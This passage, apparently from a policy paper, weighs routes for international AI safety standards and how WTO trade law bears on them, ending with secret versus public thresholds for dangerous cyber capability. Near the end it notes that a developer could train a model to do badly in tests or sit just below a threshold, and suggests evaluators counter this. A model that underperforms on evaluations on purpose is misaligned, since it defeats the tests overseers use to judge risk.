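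These ratings are judgements, and some are easier to defend than others. SC 42 gets a low mark for AI expertise because its members are general standards bodies that consult industry in their own countries. The paper suggests that AI institutes could advise them. The medium mark for legitimacy in the second model is harder to justify. A deal negotiated privately by two governments would exclude far more countries than a deal among the Seoul signatories. The two-government deal scores higher only because it includes China, which is a good reason to expect compliance but wouldn't make Kenya or Brazil feel represented.

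The example for SC 42 also looks optimistic, because NIST lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the topics that still need significant foundational research. A committee with little expertise in AI seems a poor place to start.

The paper recommends using the three models together. Allies could write a standard quickly and later submit it to SC 42, and institutes would take part in every group to keep the texts consistent. This plan is sensible for CAISI's method but works less well for thresholds, which the paper assigns to the allies because like-minded countries have a similar tolerance for risk. If the allies agreed on a threshold for dangerous hacking ability and then took it to SC 42, countries with a different tolerance would have no reason to accept it. A poorer country, for example, may prefer a somewhat riskier model to having none without making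 any technical mistake.

### What trade law adds

World Trade Organization (WTO) law gives international standards a legal weight that national ones lack. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), governments must use a relevant international standard, if one exists, as a basis for their technical regulations unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aim. A mandatory test must not restrict trade more than its aim requires, and the legitimate aims the agreement lists include national security, health, safety and the environment. A rule that follows an international standard for one of the listed aims is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

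Suppose Brazil requires imported network equipment with built-in AI to pass a Brazilian cyber test. Brazil could ignore CAISI's method if it were only an American guideline, but if SC 42 had adopted it, Brazil would have to base its test on the method or be ready to explain why it wouldn't work. In a WTO dispute, the United States would still have to show that the method would achieve the test's aims. The WTO's Appellate Body placed that burden on the complaining country in 2002, when Peru challenged European rules on which fish a company could sell as sardines, and found that Peru had met it.

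WTO members set out six principles for international standards in 2000: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Openness was decisive in 2012 in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico relied on a definition from an international agreement on dolphins. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that this definition was not an international standard because countries could join the agreement only by invitation, and a standardising body must be open to at least all WTO members.

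On that test, SC 42 very probably qualifies and the institutes' network doesn't, because the network's members decide whom to admit. A standard agreed only among the allies, or one from the US-China dialogue, would fail for the same reason. The United States has long argued that bodies other than ISO and IEC can write international standards if they follow the six principles. That argument helps engineering associations such as IEEE, but it would not help CAISI, because an agency of one government is not open to other governments.

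Governments can also rely on security exceptions. The main agreement on goods lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The agreement on services has a similar clause. The TBT agreement mentions essential security in its preamble, but how far the goods exception extends to it is unsettled.

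In 2019, a WTO panel rejected the argument, made by Russia and the United States, that each government judges for itself when the security exception applies. The dispute concerned Russian limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, and found that one did. In 2020, another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but not that it justified refusing to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari broadcasts. In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China", because they did not find the tensions grave enough to count as an emergency.

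The United States rejected those decisions and appealed. The Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so the rulings have no binding effect. Based on these precedents, Washington would struggle to justify a discriminatory AI rule against Brazil or Japan as a security measure. It might do better against China, depending on how far relations had deteriorated. The other government could not easily enforce a ruling in either case.

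Most of the trade law on standards may not apply to frontier AI, because the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers goods. Someone in Toronto who uses a model hosted in Virginia receives only answers, which looks like a service supplied across a border. In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body applied the services agreement to US limits on foreign gambling websites, which reach users in much the same way as a hosted model. A model built into a router or a robot, however, is part of a good. The status of a downloaded open-weight model is disputed, because WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether to treat downloaded software as a good, a service or something else.

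The services agreement has much weaker requirements on standards. It does not generally require governments to base their rules on international standards, though panels must take account of those standards in some disputes over licences and technical requirements. It does require a government that recognises certificates for one country's service suppliers to give other interested members an adequate chance to negotiate similar treatment. If this rule covers AI developers, the allies could start with a small recognition agreement but would have to consider India's request to join.

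In 2021 the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) committee, in practice treating AI partly as a good. Other governments could then comment before the act became law. The United States could do the same with a binding cyber test. The TBT agreement allows a shorter procedure when national security makes a rule urgent, but a government that uses it must still notify the others afterwards and consider their comments.

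### Where a secret threshold fails

The four parts of CAISSI's test would travel by different routes, and the threshold would have the most trouble on all of them.

| Route | What it suits | The problem with a threshold based on secret evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Terms, testing methods, formats for incident reports | Delegates can't judge a number without seeing its basis |
| European harmonised standards | Published methods that support a legal duty | The public must be able to read the standard |
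| Network of institutes | New methods and trial comparisons | Members without access to the evidence would have to trust those with it |
| Mutual recognition | Scores from laboratories that agree | Partners can use the score but have no reason to adopt the threshold |
| US-China dialogue | Incident warnings, levels of severity | Each side would suspect the other of choosing a convenient number |

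Under the WTO's TBT agreement, a government need not disclose such evidence if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. This lets the United States keep its evidence secret but doesn't help it persuade other countries, and no rule obliges them to adopt a threshold they can't examine.

Close intelligence allies such as Britain and Australia are a partial exception. But if they applied the American threshold at home, they would struggle, like the US government, to explain to their own developers and courts why a model had failed.

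Much of this secrecy is avoidable. The tasks have to stay secret, but the threshold could be public. For instance, it could be the ability to take over a realistic company network without human help in at least half of all attempts. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, but a developer might use it to keep a model just below the threshold or train the model to do badly in tests. Evaluators could reduce that risk by changing the tasks often and investigating suspiciously low results.

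Other governments would still want evidence that the hidden tasks measure what the public threshold describes. An institute in Singapore could build its own secret tasks using the published method and run them on the same ten models. If both sets of tasks ranked the models in nearly the same order and placed the same ones above the threshold, Brazil would have some reason to trust the American result without seeing the American tasks. If the results differed, CAISI would learn that at least one set might not measure what the threshold describes.
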